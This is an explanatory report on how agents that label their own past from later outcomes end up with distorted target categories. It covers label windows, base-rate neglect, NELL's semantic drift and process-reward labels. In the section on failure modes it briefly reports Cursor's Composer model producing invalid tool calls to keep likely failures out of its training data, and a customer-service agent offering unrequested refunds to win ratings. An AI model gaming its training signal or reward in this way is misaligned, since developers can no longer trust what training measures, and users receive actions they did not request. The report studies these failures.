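# How self-generated labels from delayed outcomes corrupt an agent's learned target categories

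## What does it mean for an agent to label its own past by what happened later?

In machine learning, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts on them and adjusts its behaviour with experience. Most learning programs start from examples that people have labelled, such as scans marked as showing a tumour or messages marked as spam. Some agents produce their own labels by recording what they observe, waiting for the outcome, and then labelling the earlier observations according to it. When a pump fails on Tuesday, a maintenance agent can label Monday's sensor readings as warning signs, retrain on them, and sound an alarm the next time it detects similar readings.

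Such an agent changes its target category, the set of observations it treats as the thing it seeks or avoids. The maintenance agent's target category is "warning signs", and a flight-booking agent's might be "successful bookings". The learned set may not match the observations the agent should treat this way, and the agent usually has no list of the correct members to check against.

### The loop

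The procedure has five steps and then starts again:

1. The agent observes and acts, and stores a record of both. The rule by which it chose its actions during this period is its behaviour policy.
2. It waits for an outcome, such as a breakdown, an election result or a user's complaint.
3. A label rule turns that outcome into labels for the earlier observations. "Mark the 24 hours before a failure" is a label rule, and each label it produces is an outcome label.
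4. The agent retrains on the labelled record, which revises its target category.
5. It acts on the revised category, and in doing so begins to collect the next record.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting system in which language-model agents complete this loop once a day. At 20:00 the agent receives questions due to resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F. It must search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the system stores the whole attempt. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the answers, attaches them to the stored attempts and updates the model. The coding-software company Cursor has a faster loop. It turns users' reactions to its Composer model into training signals and can release a retrained version every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through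 real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

An agent can be retrained without changing the model's parameters. Many agents built on language models save a note or a score to memory and read it before the next task, which also changes their behaviour.

The labels an agent gives its past depend on a rule that someone has to choose. *Long-Horizon Transformer—Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi-Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (Poland, Ravi and Helian, 2026) formally defines such a rule for 72 machines in nine factories. A 30-day stretch of sensor data ending at time t₀ is labeled 1 if at least one confirmed fault falls in the interval (t₀, t₀ + H], and 0 otherwise, where the horizon H is 7, 14 or 30 days. In the paper's long-horizon data, about 26–27% of the stretches were positive. That share depends on the rule as well as the machines, because a longer horizon includes more faults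 and raises the share even if the machines' health is unchanged. The label correctly records whether a fault occurs within the horizon, which is what the researchers want to predict, but it would be a poor measure of whether the data already show a fault developing.

*Two Birds with One Network* (2018) explains that the length of the window before failure is a compromise. A very short window gives accurate predictions but may leave no time for maintenance, while a very long one makes predictions less accurate because it relies on false assumptions about how the machine degrades.

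### Three sources of labels

A label can come from three sources, which are easy to confuse. The first is an outcome in the world, such as a pump seizing, a court ruling, or a program passing its tests. The second is a judge, a model that reads the record of an agent's attempt and classifies it as a success or a failure. The third is the model's own prediction, which it can fall back on as a label, called a pseudo-label. For example, if its classifier scores a reading as 97% likely to be a warning sign, the agent files the reading under "warning sign" for further training.

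Only an outcome from the world brings in new information. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Future-as-Label* that a judge re-evaluates the same information the predictor had, and its biases can pass into the training signal, whereas a later outcome contains evidence that nobody had at the time of the prediction. For pseudo-labels, *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) cites the data-processing inequality, under which processing data cannot add to the information it carries about its source. A model that trains on its own output should therefore gain no information it did not already contain. Such training can still help, and the leading hypothesis is that models contain knowledge that ordinary use does not easily bring out.

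Whether a judge's label reflects what actually happened depends on the record it is given. If the record includes the result of the agent's actions, such as a final screen with a booking confirmation, the judge passes on real information with some errors of its own. If the record stops before anything decisive happened, the judge's label is a guess, and a judge built on the same model as the agent is likely to guess the way the agent did. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) uses three symbols for each stored episode: U for its true worth, V for the signal from another check such as running the code, and r for the grade from the agent or a closely related model. The bias of the grade is r − U. In deployment the agent has r and sometimes V, but never U.

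Outcomes supplied by the world also pose problems, because someone or something must establish what happened. Poland and colleagues accept a fault as confirmed only when two of three sources (operator logs, controller fault codes, maintenance records) support it. Turtel and colleagues use a second language model, with access to later news, to decide whether an event occurred. That model's mistakes add noise, but it can't favour the forecasts because it never sees them.

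An accurately recorded outcome can also be due to luck. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, set up 256 artificial tasks, each with two tools, one of which had succeeded in 80–93% of its past runs and the other in 50–70%. A language model read the record of a single run and wrote a lesson from it. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given the full log of past runs and either the lesson or an irrelevant note. After a chance failure of the better tool, sessions given the lesson from that failure picked the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for sessions given the irrelevant note. These figures are averages over eleven models that differed a good deal, and the effect was much smaller where the log included an explicit statement that failures were independent of one another. The label "this went badly" was true of the run, but it was a mistake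 to apply it to the decision to use that tool.

### Which methods use which source

Hindsight relabelling treats an attempt that missed its goal as a successful attempt at whatever it did achieve. Suppose a robot sets out for one corner of a room and ends up in another. The trip earns no reward, but it is a successful example of how to reach the second corner. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez, 2021) describes the best-known version, hindsight experience replay, which replaces the goal in a stored attempt with one the agent reached and recomputes the reward.

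The label here is based on an observed outcome, the robot's final position. This works as long as some function can compute the achieved goal from the final state, which *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) lists among the method's assumptions. Language tasks rarely come with such a function. In *AgentHER* (2026), one language model takes a summary of what the agent achieved and writes a new request that the attempt would satisfy perfectly, and a second model checks the match. The label then depends partly on a model's judgment, although the method is still called hindsight.

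In self-training, a classifier learns partly from its own predictions. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) describe the standard procedure in *Self-Training*. The classifier first learns from a small set of true labels. It then labels the unlabelled examples it is most confident about, retrains on both sets together, and repeats these two steps until it can label no more examples. Selecting examples by confidence matters because if the classifier labelled everything in the first round, retraining would produce a classifier that performs the same as the original.

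Pseudo-labelling is the labelling step in this procedure, though the term is also used more broadly. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) defines a pseudo-label as a set of class probabilities that comes from a predictive model and was not given as part of the learning problem. A language model can also sample many answers to a question and take the majority vote as its label, but however many it samples, the label includes no evidence about the case from outside the model.

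Real systems mix labels from observed outcomes with labels from their own predictions. For example, a maintenance agent may have outcomes for the few pumps that failed while it was monitoring them, and label the rest of its records with its own predictions.

### Why agents do this

Good labels are scarce. In specialised fields, labelling requires experts, which Kage and colleagues describe as laborious and often prohibitively expensive. Automatic checks also take work to build. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, note that a rule-based checker for a phone agent needs separate engineering for every task.

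Labeling by outcome takes almost no human effort by comparison. Turtel and colleagues write that "time creates free supervision," and their results support this. They trained a 32-billion-parameter language model on 5,120 forecasting questions with known outcomes. On an independent set of human-written questions, its Brier score (the squared error of its probabilities, so lower is better) improved by 27%, its calibration error fell by half, and it beat a model seven times its size. Han and colleagues' system draws about 2,000 candidate questions a day from public websites without human annotation.

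Agents fall back on model judges and self-grading because they usually have to store something about an episode before anyone knows whether it went well. At that point, a model's opinion is the only label available.

### A pump, and the terms for measuring error

The running example in this report is a maintenance agent with 10,000 hourly readings from a pump, covering a little under fourteen months. The pump failed 20 times in that period, and the five readings before each failure carry a real fault signature. So 100 readings, or 1%, belong to the category "warning sign", and the other 9,900 are healthy. The agent has only the readings and the times of the 20 failures.

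Suppose that after some training the agent flags 200 readings as warning signs, and that 80 of the 200 are real.

| Term | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Target category | The observations the agent treats as the thing it seeks or avoids | The 200 flagged readings (the true set has 100) |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that truly belong to the category, before any evidence about a single case | 100 of 10,000 = 1% |
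| Precision | Share of cases labelled positive that truly are positive | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| Recall | Share of truly positive cases that are labelled positive | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of truly negative cases that are labelled positive | 120 of 9,900 = 1.2% |

Failure-prediction papers tend to report recall first. In *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning* (2025), one model caught 27 of 39 real early warnings five minutes ahead, a recall of 69%. Recall does not measure how many false alarms an operator would have to put up with.

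Results from AI judges show that precision and recall can move independently. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared judges with expert verdicts on web agents' attempts and found none with a precision above 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts they passed had failed. On 292 attempts from the same collection, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a precision of 77–89% for current language-model judges, but a recall of only 35–65%. These judges pass fewer failures than earlier ones did, but they reject a large share of the successes. An agent trained on such verdicts inherits both kinds of error. Wang and colleagues used several judges as the reward in training and found that more accurate judges produced better agents. Their best judge agreed with human annotators on 90.9% of 931 phone-agent attempts.

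### Four ways the category can go wrong

The category can grow too broad, because a rule that labels every reading from the day before a failure includes healthy readings along with faulty ones. If the agent ignores the base rate of failures, it can trust an alarm that is wrong more often than right. It can also get stuck in a confirmation loop, where a wrong label trains the model to repeat that label with more confidence. Finally, the agent's actions can limit its evidence. If it stops the pump at every alarm, it never finds out whether the pump would have kept running.

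Deployed and simulated agents already show some of this. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a customer-service agent with a memory of past cases came to associate refunds with high ratings and offered them to customers who had not asked. Cursor's Composer model shaped its own training evidence. The training process discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool call, and Composer came to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This kept those failures out of the training data until Cursor began to count them as negative examples.

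Researchers have mostly studied these failures separately. Psychologists of judgement have long studied base-rate neglect, while reinforcement learning researchers study how data depend on the behaviour policy. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) list shortcut learning (reliance on a cue that merely accompanies the target), confirmation bias in self-training, and repeated training on model-generated data as related lines of work with different causes and consequences. They study an end state that several kinds of bias can produce, in which training stabilises while the model stays wrong. They trained a classifier on chest X-rays selected so that every diseased patient had been imaged one way and every healthy patient another. Although every disease label was correct, the classifier's accuracy fell from 97.9% on validation images with the same pattern to about 40% when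 they broke the pattern.

In the pump agent, the four failures can make one another worse. A label rule that is too wide leads to more alarms, the agent's confident false alarms go back into training as pseudo-labels, and each precautionary shutdown removes a chance to see that the pump was healthy.

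## Why does the learned category grow too broad?

An outcome is evidence that something earlier mattered, but it does not identify what. When the pump fails, the agent can infer that the trouble began earlier, but not which readings show it. A rule such as "mark the 24 hours before a failure" therefore marks every reading in that period, including unrelated ones. If the agent then uses the category to find more members and retrains on them, each false member can bring in others that resemble it.

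### What a 24-hour window teaches the pump agent

The pump failed 20 times, so the rule marks 20 × 24 = 480 readings as warning signs, provided no two windows overlap. Only the five readings before each failure carry the fault signature, so 100 of these labels are correct and the other 380 are on healthy readings. The labels therefore have a recall of 100% and a precision of 100/480, or 21%.

A classifier fitted to these labels estimates how likely each kind of reading is to have a positive label. Suppose the fault signature is distinctive, and healthy readings before a failure look like healthy readings at any other time. Every reading with the signature has a positive label, so the classifier scores it near 100%. Of the 9,900 healthy readings, 380 have a positive label, so a healthy reading scores about 3.8%. With an alarm threshold of 50%, the agent flags exactly the 100 readings with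 the fault signature, although nearly four-fifths of its positive labels were wrong.

The category grows when the healthy readings inside the windows have something in common. Suppose the pump tends to fail after hard use, and 200 of the 300 healthy readings taken under heavy load fall inside a window. A heavy-load reading then has a two-in-three chance of a positive label, so the classifier flags all 300. The learned category is now "fault signature or heavy load", which contains 400 readings and has a precision of 25%. Heavy load may well help predict a failure, but a mechanic who opens the pump after every busy shift will mostly find no fault.

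Engineers often make this worse by giving scarce positive labels extra weight so that the two classes count equally. In the simple case, where healthy readings all look alike, each positive label would count as much as 19.8 negative ones, and the score of a healthy reading would rise from 3.8% to 44%. The classifier would then flag any kind of reading that falls inside a window more than 4.8% of the time, which is the average for all readings. Slightly warmer weather before a few of the failures could be enough to make it flag warm-weather readings. A very flexible model can also memorise the 380 mislabelled readings individually and flag new readings that lie close to them.

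### Choosing the length of the window

For a window of w readings, the precision of the labels is min(w, 5)/w and their recall is min(w, 5)/5.

| Readings marked before each failure | Total marked | Real signs among them | Precision of labels | Recall of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 240 | 100 | 42% | 100% |
| 24 | 480 | 100 | 21% | 100% |
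| 72 | 1,440 | 100 | 7% | 100% |

The five-reading window is perfect only because the signs in the example begin exactly five hours before every failure. If they began two hours before ten of the failures and eight hours before the other ten, there would still be 100 real signs, but a five-reading window would catch 70 of them and also mark 30 healthy readings. Precision and recall would both be 70%, and no single window length would suit both kinds of failure.

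Windows that are too short can do more damage than windows that are too long. A two-reading window labels 40 of the 100 signature readings positive and the other 60 negative. If the five readings before a failure look alike, the classifier scores the signature at 40%, which is below the threshold, and the agent never sounds an alarm. By contrast, as long as healthy readings have nothing in common, an ordinary healthy reading would not score above 50% until the window reached 253 readings, or ten and a half days. An engineer who is unsure of the right length therefore has some reason to choose a longer window, and then to check what else tends to happen in the days before a failure.

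Language researchers met the same problem with distant supervision, which Sterckx, Demeester and colleagues describe in *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation* (2015). A program takes a known fact, such as that Barack Obama was born in the US, and labels every sentence that mentions both Obama and the US as expressing that fact, even one about Obama ending US military involvement in the Iraq War. One fix is to assume only that at least one of the sentences expresses the fact, and let the training procedure work out which. The pump agent could likewise assume that each 24-hour window contains at least one warning sign. Sterckx and colleagues object that such methods are cumbersome to train and sensitive to their starting values. They instead had a person spend about five minutes per relation labelling the grammatical patterns that connect the two names. Filtering sentences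 by these labels raised precision but lowered recall somewhat, and they then recovered recall by adding sentences similar to the ones that passed.

### How a false member brings in its neighbours

Errors from a window arise in a single round of labelling, but errors compound when an agent uses a category's existing members to find new ones. Researchers call this semantic drift. The agent derives faulty patterns from unrelated members, those patterns admit more unrelated members, and the category moves away from the meaning of its original examples.

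A category can drift even if the agent gets no worse at judging true members. Suppose each member leads the agent to one new member per round. A true member leads to another true one 95% of the time, a false member leads only to false ones, and nothing ever leaves the category. The precision of the new members in round n is then 0.95 × 0.975ⁿ⁻¹, which is 95% in the first round, 86% in the fifth and 76% in the tenth. The error rate starting from a true member stays at 5%, but precision falls because a growing share of the searches start from a false member.

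The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), which Carnegie Mellon University set running in January 2010 to collect facts from the web, drifted in this way. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe its design. NELL began with 123 categories, such as cities and emotions, and 55 relations between things, each with 10 to 15 correct examples. Four programs proposed additions:

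- One learned phrases that surround known members, such as "mayor of X".
- Another searched for web lists and tables containing known members and extracted the other entries.
- A third classified names by their form, including their endings and capital letters.
- The last inferred new relations from relations NELL already believed.

Another component promoted a candidate to a belief if one program gave it a probability above 90%, or if several programs proposed it with less confidence. The programs then retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs, and the next round began. This version of NELL never demoted a belief.

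NELL completed 66 rounds in 67 days and promoted 242,453 beliefs. Human judges checked 100 random beliefs from each third of the run, and estimated precision fell from 90% in rounds 1–22 to 71% in rounds 23–44 and 57% in rounds 45–66. Multiplying the estimated error rates by the number of promotions gives about 8,900 wrong additions in the first third and 32,700 in the last, even though NELL promoted slightly fewer beliefs in the last third.

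Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. NELL learned the easiest facts first, so later rounds needed more accurate extraction to reach the same precision, and its mistakes led it to learn more mistakes. The three overall figures don't show how much each cause contributed, but the results for individual categories help a little. In samples of 25 beliefs, precision for the city category was still 96% in the final third. Precision for the card-game category, which web spam had polluted from the start, fell from 40% to 20% to 0%, while promotions per third rose from 584 to 2,472. The category came to include strings like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". A shortage of easy facts would not by itself explain why a category that was mostly wrong began to grow about four times as fast.

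### Internet cookies

NELL's best-known error, described in a New York Times article excerpted in Moral Machines' *Machine Learning Project at Carnegie Mellon* (2010), involved baked goods. NELL had been good at recognising them, including pies, breads, cakes and cookies, until its noun-phrase classifier added "Internet cookies" to the category. From the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", NELL then inferred that other things people delete were likely baked goods, so "I deleted my files" led it to add computer files too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, said the cookies error started a "whole avalanche of mistakes". He corrected it and restarted NELL's training on the category.

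Carlson and colleagues trace a similar error through NELL's programs. NELL had classified "cookies" as baked goods, which is correct for the edible kind. The phrase-learning program then learned the pattern "X are enabled in" from web text about browser cookies and used it to propose "persistent cookies" as a baked good. The program that classified names by their form gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies", so the two programs agreed and NELL accepted the proposal. NELL's designers had relied on such agreement to guard against errors. If two programs each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same case only 1% of the time. Here the errors were not independent, because both came from the same ambiguous word.

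Mutually exclusive categories slow this kind of drift. NELL's designers declared that certain pairs of categories, such as athletes and cities, could have no members in common. NELL would not add a candidate to one category if it already belonged to the other. It also used the members of each category as negative examples for the other, and dropped phrases and web lists that matched too many of them. For instance, if NELL had had a large category of computer data, "I deleted my X" would have matched many of its members, and NELL could have rejected the phrase as evidence that X is a baked good.

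This protection depends on the rival category existing and filling up early enough. According to the excerpt in Moral Machines, NELL apparently lacked the knowledge about baked goods or the Internet needed to correct the mistake. Without demotion, a phrase also stays in whichever of two mutually exclusive categories it enters first, so an early error can block the correct classification. The researchers had left NELL unassisted for six months, by which time it was much less accurate on about a quarter of its categories and relations than on the rest. They then began to scan each category and relation for about five minutes every two weeks and correct blatant errors. Later versions of NELL could also delete beliefs, and its accuracy improved over the following years.

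The pump agent could use the same method by keeping a separate category for planned tests, when the readings look odd for a known reason. But the categories have to be mutually exclusive. "Heavy load" would be a poor competing category, because a pump can be under heavy load and failing at the same time, and the agent would then discard real warning signs.

### When a right answer labels the steps before it

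Language models that write out their reasoning have a problem similar to the pump agent's. The outcome is whether the final answer is right, and the earlier observations are the steps that led to it. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner that Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022, used a very simple rule for labels. A model wrote out its reasoning for many questions, kept the attempts that ended in the correct answer, trained on them and tried again. When it failed a question, it was given the correct answer as a hint and wrote reasoning that led there. Every step in a kept attempt became an example of good reasoning, even if it was unsound or irrelevant to the answer.

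Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has the same weakness. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls an attempt a "flawed positive" if it reaches the correct answer through at least one logically invalid step. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a flawed positive earns as much as a flawless solution.

One alternative is to score each step separately with a second model, called a process reward model. Training this model requires step labels, and human labels are expensive, so researchers estimate them. They give a model the problem and the solution up to and including the step being labeled, and have it finish the solution N times. If M of the N continuations reach the correct answer, the step's estimated chance of success is M/N. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*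 and other papers trace this idea to the systems Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes a soft label, which is M/N itself, from a hard label, which is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does.

Such a label measures how likely the model is to reach a solution, while the scorer is supposed to learn whether the latest step is correct. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model corrects it in 10% of its continuations. A good hard label requires only one successful continuation, so with eight continuations the wrong step has a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of getting one. If the model corrects the error 20% of the time, the chance rises to 83%. Correct steps can also get bad labels. On a hard problem where only 10% of continuations from a correct step succeed, 43% of correct steps would get a bad label.

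Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared continuation labels with human labels on 3,400 solutions and found errors in both directions. On problems the labelling model could rarely solve, the labels tended to place the first error too early. On problems it could usually solve, they tended to place it too late, because the model at first repaired the mistake and failed only after more errors had accumulated. A more capable labelling model therefore does not remove the problem, and it can broaden the category of "good steps" by repairing mistakes in steps that are then labelled good.

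### How often right answers follow wrong steps

In *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of whether models can find errors in mathematical reasoning, human annotators found wrong steps in solutions with correct final answers much more often when the problems were harder. The share of these solutions with a wrong step was 3.5% on the easiest of four problem sets, 18.8% and 32.2% on the next two, and 51.8% on the hardest.

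Later measurements cover more kinds of task but rely more on automatic judgement. In the *FAPO* experiments, a language-model judge found flawed reasoning in 20–40% of the correct attempts by three models. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports 50–69% for three small models, across 10,734 records of reasoning. It counts every correct answer whose reasoning scored below 0.8 on the paper's own scale. That standard differs from finding a definite error, so the higher figures do not show that the problem is getting worse.

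Stronger models still reach correct answers through flawed steps. On the engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), the five best models got 94–98% of final answers right even at the advanced level. Domain experts still marked flawed steps inside correct answers, and the automatic checks found only 36% of those. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), larger models steadily got more answers right, but the trend was much less clear when the steps also had to be valid.

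### What models learn from these step labels

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained scorers on different labels and tested them on *ProcessBench*. The test's F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a scorer finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it passes a flawless one. Scorers trained on the same 860,000 examples reached 40.1 with continuation labels and 46.5 with labels from a language-model judge. A scorer trained on only 264,000 human-labelled examples reached 56.5.

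The two accuracies show whether the learned category was too broad or too narrow. On the hardest problems, a scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's public labels passed 95% of the flawless solutions but located the error in only 4% of the flawed ones, because it accepted nearly every step as good. The scorer trained on the 860,000 examples located more errors, 12.1%, but passed only 54.4% of the flawless solutions, so its category was also too narrow in places. The contrast with human labels was sharpest for solutions that reached the right answer despite a wrong step, where the outcome is most misleading. On those solutions, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located 3.8% of the errors on average, compared with 38.2% for the same model trained on human labels.

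Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the examples where the continuation labels and a judge agreed on the location of the error. This kept about 40% of the data, and a scorer trained on it did about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. *SCAN* instead softened the labels of steps just before the apparent error and adjusted them for how often the labelling model could solve the problem. The score on *ProcessBench* rose from 19.9 to 59.1 without help from a stronger model.

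Another approach is to apply the outcome label only to the end of the solution, where it is known to belong. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a scorer estimates two probabilities for each step: α, the chance that the step breaks a valid line of reasoning, and β, the chance that it repairs an invalid one. If p is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β. The scorer applies this formula step by step to the end, where the outcome label indicates whether the final state was valid. A correct answer can then mean that every step was sound or that the model made an error and recovered, and human step labels on a smaller set of solutions help the scorer distinguish these cases. This scorer achieved 65.8 at finding errors, compared with 56.6 for one that had only the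 human step labels and 37.6 for one that copied the outcome onto every step.

### When a broad category does no harm

The scorer with the worst labels in that last comparison, the one trained on copied outcomes, was better at choosing answers. When Gan and colleagues used the scorers to choose among 8 to 128 candidates, it picked a correct answer 73.9% of the time on average, against 69.1% for the scorer trained on human step labels. It was also better at guiding a search through partial solutions. The two scorers also had different training examples, and the outcome data had been through a quality filter, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. Still, the reversal in choosing answers makes sense, because the researchers used only the score at the final step, where the outcome is very nearly the right label. Whether a category is too broad depends on what the agent uses it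 for. For example, "readings within 24 hours of a failure" is a sound category for scheduling a spare pump but a bad one for diagnosing a fault.

A broad category can also be worth its false alarms when a miss is expensive. The pump agent flags 400 readings, 300 of them only because of heavy load. At $200 per inspection, its alarms cost $80,000. If an inspection in the last five hours before a failure prevents it, the agent avoids 20 failures and saves money when each failure costs more than $4,000. An agent that flagged only the 100 real signs would prevent the same failures for $20,000. The extra breadth therefore wastes $60,000, but finding out how to remove it may cost more.

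In a similar case involving step labels, Zhang and colleagues varied how many of the eight continuations had to succeed before a step counted as good. Requiring only one success worked best both for finding errors and for choosing answers, and results got worse as the rule became stricter. A strict rule rejects many sound steps on hard problems, and in these experiments that did more harm than accepting some bad ones.

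An overly broad category can help an agent early in training. In the *FAPO* experiments, flawed positives helped a model improve quickly while it could rarely produce a fully correct solution, but held it back later. Treating them as failures from the start slowed early progress but improved the final results. Ding and colleagues therefore gave flawed positives a reward of 0, halfway between success and failure. Training reinforces attempts that score above their group's average, so it reinforces flawed positives while most attempts fail and discourages them once most succeed.

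Broad labels can still work if their errors average out, as they did for the pump agent when healthy readings had nothing in common. This requires a real sign to be labelled positive more often than not, and each kind of healthy reading to appear often enough outside the windows. Heavy load did not meet the second condition, because 200 of its 300 readings fell inside a window. If the agent had another 1,000 hours of heavy load with no failure nearby, the share inside a window would drop to 200 in 1,300, or 15%, and heavy load would drop out of the category. No number of extra readings from quiet periods would have this effect. Averaging out also requires that the model cannot memorise individual labels and that its threshold suits the way its training weighted the two classes.

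Averaging works best on labels that come from outside the agent and do not change with its mistakes. NELL read a vast amount of varied text, but each phrase it wrongly added to a category changed the patterns it used to read the rest, so more reading could add support for the same error.

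## What happens when the agent ignores how rare its target is?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose the pump agent's detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 90 of the 100 real warning signs, but also 495 of the 9,900 healthy readings. Only 90 of its 585 flags are real, a precision of 15%.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and shows where it comes from. The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a base rate of 1% means odds of 1/99. The rule then reads:

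odds after a flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The factor in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the detector flags a real sign than a healthy reading. Here it is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. The odds rise from 1/99 to 18/99, which is a probability of 15%. The probability is still low, even though the flag is strong evidence, because the starting odds were very low.

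### What a balanced training set does

Engineers often train a classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008), which uses simulated data from the Gaia space telescope to test a method for finding quasars, says this helps the algorithm find the boundary between the classes. But the starting odds in such a training set are 1, so a classifier trained on it multiplies 1 by 18 and gives a probability of 18/19, or about 95%, when the true probability for the same flag is 15%.

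The difference can reverse a decision. If stopping the pump costs $10,000 and a failure costs $50,000, a 95% chance of failure means an expected loss of about $47,000, so the agent should stop the pump. At 15%, the expected loss is about $7,700, so keeping the pump running is cheaper.

This error is called base-rate neglect, a term from psychology. *Two base rates, two weights* (Shavit, 2026) cites Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 prediction studies and Bar-Hillel's 1980 cab problem as the classic demonstrations. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a well-known example from breast cancer screening. If 1% of women have breast cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive mammogram have it, but many people, including physicians, give a much higher figure. The machine version comes from the data rather than a lapse of judgement, because 95% is the right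 answer for a pump that spends half its time failing.

### Correcting the odds

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Let t be the share of positives in the training set and b the true base rate. For a reading x, the classifier's odds are

[p(x | sign) ÷ p(x | healthy)] × [t ÷ (1 − t)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio of the reading, which does not depend on how many examples of each class the training set contains. Only the second bracket is wrong, so the agent replaces it with the true prior odds:

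corrected odds = reported odds × [b ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ [t ÷ (1 − t)]

For the pump, the odds are 18 × (1/99) ÷ 1 = 18/99, which is again a probability of about 15%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives a version for any number of classes, which multiplies each class's probability by its true share divided by its training share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that, with two classes, the correction is equivalent to moving the alarm threshold. To raise an alarm only when a warning sign is more likely than not, a pump agent should require a reported probability above 99%. Giving scarce positives extra weight distorts the probabilities in the same way as balancing the training set. In the earlier example, a weight of 19.8 raised the score of an ordinary healthy reading from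 3.8% to 44%, and dividing the odds by that weight brings it back to 3.8%.

The formula assumes that the examples of each class look the same in training as they do in use. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) tested several ways of balancing data on five public datasets and two kinds of tree-based model. Discarding negatives until the classes were equal in size raised the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 5.2 to 18.6 percentage points. Standard measures of how well the models separated the classes barely changed, and one improved slightly, so an engineer who watched only those measures would have missed the damage.

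SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial positives by interpolating between real ones. It did much less harm in Liu's tests, raising the gap to 6.1 points. But the odds correction does not work for SMOTE, because the artificial examples change what the positive class looks like as well as how common it is. Refitting the probabilities on separate data that SMOTE had not altered reduced the gap to 2.1 points.

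The agent also needs to know the true base rate. If it has no reliable record of failures, it can work backwards from the share of readings it flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

For the pump, this is (5.85% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%) = 1%. When the target is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate a lot. If the agent used 5.5% instead of 5%, it would estimate a base rate of 0.4%, less than half the true figure. Repeating the estimate over several rounds of self-training can add further error.

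### How storing and copying change the base rate

An agent that labels its own past data can unintentionally balance its training set. Suppose the pump agent stores ten copies of every warning sign, because they are valuable, and keeps only one in ten healthy readings to save space. Its memory then holds 1,000 positives and 990 negatives. Every label is correct, but the base rate in the data has risen from 1% to about 50%.

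In general, if the agent stores c copies of each positive and keeps a fraction k of the negatives, it multiplies the prior odds by c/k. Here the factor is 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. An agent that logs c and k can divide its reported odds by 100 and recover the right probability.

The formula works only if the agent discards healthy readings at random. Suppose it keeps all 300 healthy readings taken under heavy load, because they look interesting, and only 690 of the other 9,600. Heavy load then accounts for 30% of the healthy examples instead of 3%, and no single multiplier can correct every probability. The formula also can't fix a label rule that is too wide. Marking the 24 hours before each failure as positive raises the share of positive labels from 1% to 4.8%, but the added positives are mislabeled healthy readings, so they also change what the category contains.

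Developers of language-model agents often discard all failures. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a training set built from 4,413 generated attempts. A judge found at least one error in 1,542 of them, and the researchers kept only the other 2,871, which raised the share of judged successes from 65% to 100%. This filtering is reasonable if a model only has to imitate good attempts, but the model cannot learn from the filtered set how often attempts fail. Without failures, the training odds of success are infinite, so no correction can recover that rate. Relabelling goals also shifts the balance, because it turns failures into additional successes.

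The filter also depends on the judge. On a sample of 100 attempts, a second judge agreed with the first 91% of the time. This suggests that which of the two judges was used made little difference, but both could be wrong about the same attempts.

### How accurate judges are

When an agent trains on attempts that a judge has passed, the judge's precision is the share of those attempts that really succeeded. *AgentRewardBench* measured precision for one judge model, GPT-4o mini, with four input formats. It was 60.7% when the judge saw neither a screenshot nor a text outline of the final page, 64.5% with the screenshot alone, and 62.1% with both. More information about the final page made little difference, and in every format at least 35% of the attempts the judge passed had failed.

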